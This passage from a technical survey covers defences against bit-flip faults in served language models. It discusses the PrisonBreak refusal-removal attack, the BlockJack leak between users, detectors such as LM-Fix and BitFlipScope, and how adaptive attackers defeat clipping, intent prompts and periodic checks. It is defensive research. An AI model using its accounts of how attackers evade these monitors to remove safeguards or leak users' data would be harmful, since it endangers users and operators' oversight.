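LM-Fix also detected all the PrisonBreak attacks in a test with 5 to 25 flips, but the researchers ran that test only on the FP8 version of Llama 3.2 3B. In the earlier experiments by Zahran and colleagues, 25 flips raised the attack's success rate on that version to only 13 per cent. The result should carry over to more vulnerable formats, since LM-Fix checks for changed numbers and not for harmful answers.

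To repair a fault, LM-Fix finds the layer whose output has changed, then narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights. It recovers the original values by solving equations. Suppose a neuron has two weights, the test inputs are 2 and 3, and the stored correct output is 11. If the first weight is known to be 1, the damaged second weight must have been (11 − 2 × 1) ÷ 3 = 3. The method treats the stored bits as whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer and needs 1.9 to 5 per cent more memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that it is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

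Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) argue in *BitFlipScope* that LM-Fix's fixed test text may leave some parts of the network inactive, and that an attacker who knows the text could exploit this. A mixture-of-experts model seems especially exposed, because the test would miss damage to any expert that the text doesn't use. The stored result for each text takes up less than a kilobyte, so an operator could keep many secret texts and switch between them. Nobody appears to have tested LM-Fix against an attacker who knows how it works.

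The test can miss a brief arithmetic fault that corrupts a reply and disappears before the test starts. The test also requires identical numbers every time, but Yamamoto and Matsuura found that recomputing the same text on a GPU can give slightly different results without any fault. An exact comparison might therefore raise false alarms on a busy server.

### BitFlipScope

Karamat and colleagues' program looks for the damaged part of a model once the operator suspects a fault. If a clean copy is available, the program feeds both copies the same text and compares them block by block (a block is a group of layers). The damage lies in the first block where the two clearly differ. The program then compares hashes within that block, and finally individual weights. In their example, this cuts the comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million.

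Without a clean copy, the program strengthens and weakens each block's contribution in turn and measures how the model's error count changes. Strengthening a damaged block makes the output much worse, while weakening it helps. For a model with 32 blocks, this takes 64 to 256 runs over a set of test questions.

The researchers emulated damaging flips in two Llama models with 8-bit weights. The program found the right block in all eight single-fault tests without a clean copy. It then switched off that block's contribution, which restored most of the lost accuracy on a general knowledge test:

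| Model | Before the flip | After the flip | After switching off the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

With a clean copy, replacing the damaged weights restored the original accuracy in full.

These flips nearly destroyed the models, so an operator would have noticed them anyway. PrisonBreak reduces accuracy far less, so a search based on knowledge questions might not detect it. The repair without a clean copy also carries a safety risk, because switching off a block might weaken refusal, and Karamat and colleagues measured only accuracy. For a model that must refuse harmful requests, reloading clean weights is the better choice when possible.

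### Making a model harder to damage

Some defences try to limit the effect of a bit flip rather than detect it. Two well-known examples, Aegis and NeuroPots, were published in 2023, when most research in this area concerned image classifiers.

Aegis adds small classifiers inside a network so that the network can answer before abnormal values from a damaged layer spread further. NeuroPots plants decoy neurons that look like good targets to an attacker, monitors them and restores their weights after an attack. Coalson and colleagues explain that neither transfers easily to language models, because Aegis needs retraining, which takes a lot of computation at that scale, and NeuroPots monitors the weights that matter most to classification accuracy, which an attack on refusal may not change.

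*Rotated Robustness* proposes a method that needs no retraining. A flipped weight does the most damage when its input is unusually large. The method mixes the inputs so no single weight receives an extreme value, and adjusts the weights so the layer computes the same result. For example, fully spreading an input of 64 over 4,096 positions leaves 64 ÷ √4,096 = 1 in each.

The defence works well against random flips. In 1,000 emulated trials with a very high error rate, an unprotected 7-billion-weight Qwen model collapsed 3.4 per cent of the time and the protected version never did. With the defence, reproducing one chosen fault that ruins the model took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes instead of one. On an H200 server GPU, the protected models took 5 to 14 per cent longer to process a prompt and up to 10 per cent longer to generate each token. The tests covered only 8-bit weights, not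 the scales they share, and measured language ability rather than refusal.

### Countermeasures against PrisonBreak

Coalson and colleagues measured refusal when they tested four countermeasures against their own attack. For each countermeasure, they emulated the faults in three models using the original bit flips. They then retested three of the countermeasures with flips chosen by an attacker who knew about the defence. The table shows average attack success rates.

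| Countermeasure | Without it | With it | Attacker knows about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger: limits the values passed between blocks | 87% | 87% | not tested |
| Weight clipping: returns each weight to its layer's original range | 87% | 10% | 70% |
| SafeDecoding: uses a second, safer version of the model to guide the answer | 89% | 42% | 86% |
| Intention Analysis: tells the model to consider the user's intent first | 89% | 8% | 89% |

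Ranger failed because language models normally produce some very large values, so its limits were too loose to catch the damage. Weight clipping and Intention Analysis reduced harmful answers to about the level of undamaged models, but only against an attacker who had not prepared for them. Enough harmful changes fit within the range that clipping allows, and an attacker who knows the instruction that Intention Analysis adds can choose bit flips that work with that instruction in place.

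The figures in the last column are for an attacker who knows the defence in full. An operator who keeps the wording of the instruction secret might do better, but the researchers didn't test that.

Weight clipping may be more useful against accidental faults than against attackers, who can adapt to it. In the random-fault tests by Horvath and colleagues, enormous weights caused much of the loss of refusal, and clipping would remove them. However, it would not restore the original values, and nobody seems to have measured refusal after clipping a randomly damaged model.

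### Protecting the serving records

None of these methods protects the records that keep users' data separate. After BlockJack, the vLLM and Sonar developers proposed patches that keep a second, independent record of which blocks the program has assigned to each request. Before using a block-table entry, the program compares the two records and rejects any mismatch.

In the earlier example, a fault changed Anna's first block from 1 to 3. The second record would still list block 1, so the program would detect the mismatch and stop before it read Ben's text. The same comparison prevents an attacker from inserting text into somebody else's request.

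In tests by Wang and colleagues, both patches rejected every corrupted entry, and requests without a fault finished normally. The comparison adds work to each request, but the researchers give no figure for the slowdown.

The patches guard against a table entry that changes after the program has written it. They would not catch a mistake in the original assignment, as in some of the bugs collected in *KVGUARD*, because both records would contain the same error. They also do not protect against a corrupted GPU page table, which lets an attacker bypass the serving program.

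An operator can also give each customer a separate copy of the serving program with its own cache. A wrong block number then can't lead to another customer's text. This costs more, because the copies can't process different customers' requests together or share cached text.

Faults in the cached values need a different check. Yamamoto and Matsuura wrote one for vLLM that stores a hash of each shared block and recomputes it whenever a new request uses the block. If the hash has changed, vLLM discards the block and reprocesses the text. The check caught all 120 emulated bit flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without faults. Speed was about the same with the check (13.8 tokens per second) as without it (13.7).

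That speed test was run under favourable conditions. The system handled one request at a time on a computer whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary GPU server, it would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block to the main processor. A system prompt of 1,600 tokens fills 100 blocks, so each request with a prompt of that length would require copying about 225 megabytes.

The check also misses any bit that flips in the short gap between the hash comparison and the GPU reading the block. *SILK* (2026) describes a hardware design that would close this gap. A circuit between the memory and the AI chip checks weights and cached values as they arrive, and the chip holds back any output that depends on them until the checks pass. The design requires new hardware, so it can't protect GPUs that operators already own.

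### Accidents, attackers and leaks

The defences differ in which problems they address:

| Defence | Accidental faults | Deliberate faults | Leaks between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Repairs single flips, but misses wrong arithmetic | Blocks attacks that rely on single flips | Protects page tables and block tables equally |
| Hash of all weights | Finds lasting damage to weights | Finds lasting damage to weights | No protection |
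| LM-Fix | Finds most damage to weights | Found every PrisonBreak attack on one model | No protection |
| Validation of block assignments | Stops a changed table entry | Stops BlockJack | Stops leaks through the block table |
| Hash of shared cached text | Finds damaged cached values | Finds most, apart from a short gap | No protection |
| Separate serving programs | No protection for the weights | No protection for the weights | Stops a wrong block number from reaching another customer |

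Stealing a model can be harder to detect than damaging it. DeepSteal leaves the victim's weights and records unchanged, so every check on them passes. The operator has to prevent the attack in hardware or keep untrusted programs off the machine.

### How many replies escape between checks

A periodic check limits the harm from a fault but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a service answers 20 requests a second and checks its weights every ten minutes. If a fault strikes at a random moment, the average wait until the next check is half the interval:

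replies before the check = 20 per second × 600 seconds ÷ 2 = 6,000

In the worst case, the fault strikes just after a check and the service sends 12,000 replies.

Most of these replies would be harmless. If one request in 1,000 asks for something harmful, the model receives about six such requests during the average wait. The smaller Llama 2 model in the PrisonBreak experiments answered 2 of 159 harmful requests before the flips and 138 afterwards. At those rates, the service would answer about five of the six harmful requests, whereas without the flips it would most likely answer none.

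An attacker who knows the schedule can attack right after a check and have the full ten minutes until the next one. Irregular intervals make this harder, and shorter intervals reduce the harm in every case. With a check every ten seconds, the average falls from 6,000 replies to 100.

Frequent checks need not slow a model much. Running LM-Fix after every reply slowed Llama 3.1 8B by 4 per cent. At 20 requests a second, checking every ten seconds would mean one check per 200 replies and a slowdown of roughly 0.02 per cent. This estimate assumes that a check takes about as long on a busy server as it did in the researchers' test.

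Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals can be safe because Rowhammer is slow. They cite GPUHammer, which took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. But attackers spend most of that time looking for vulnerable memory cells, which they can do before they touch the model. In the physical BlockJack tests, the final flip took a median of 15 seconds.

When a check fails, the operator knows only that the fault happened after the last successful check, so every reply since then is suspect. Reloading the model corrects future replies, but it can't take back a harmful reply or another user's diagnosis that has already been sent.

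### What a test of a deployed system should measure

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether these defences work. PrisonBreak removed most refusals with little loss of accuracy, and a BlockJack leak requires no change to the model.

Two versions of a model can be equally accurate in normal use but differ in how well they withstand faults. *RegionAlign* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) changed the order in which models store their weights, which barely affected their normal performance, and emulated bit flips in one small region of memory. In one reordered model, a single flip raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.5 to 68.3. Flips in the same region of the original version had almost no effect. A test should therefore use the exact version that the operator runs, with the same number format and memory layout.

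It should also cover the whole service, including the filter and the serving program, and inject faults while requests are in progress. Three results matter most:

- **Refusal:** how many harmful requests the model answers with and without the fault. People should read a sample of the answers, since automated judges disagree so widely. Harmless requests belong in the test too, because a model that produces only gibberish also gives no harmful answers.
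- **Filter decisions:** how many harmful texts pass and how many harmless ones the filter blocks. The test should include invalid scores and a filter that has crashed, to confirm that the program fails closed.
- **Separation between users:** whether one user's text affects another's reply. The tester can give each simulated user a unique code word and search every other reply for it. Altered answers need a separate comparison with the answers from a run without faults, because a leak can change medical advice without repeating any particular word.

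For each fault, the tester should also record how long the service took to detect it and how many replies it sent in the meantime.

Tests should include both random bit flips and flips chosen by someone who knows the defences. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* shows why both are necessary. The researchers had a robot arm put a block in a bowl and emulated faults by changing its model's weights in software. The undamaged model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 16 of 20 with 100 random flips, but failed every time with changes equivalent to 100 chosen flips.
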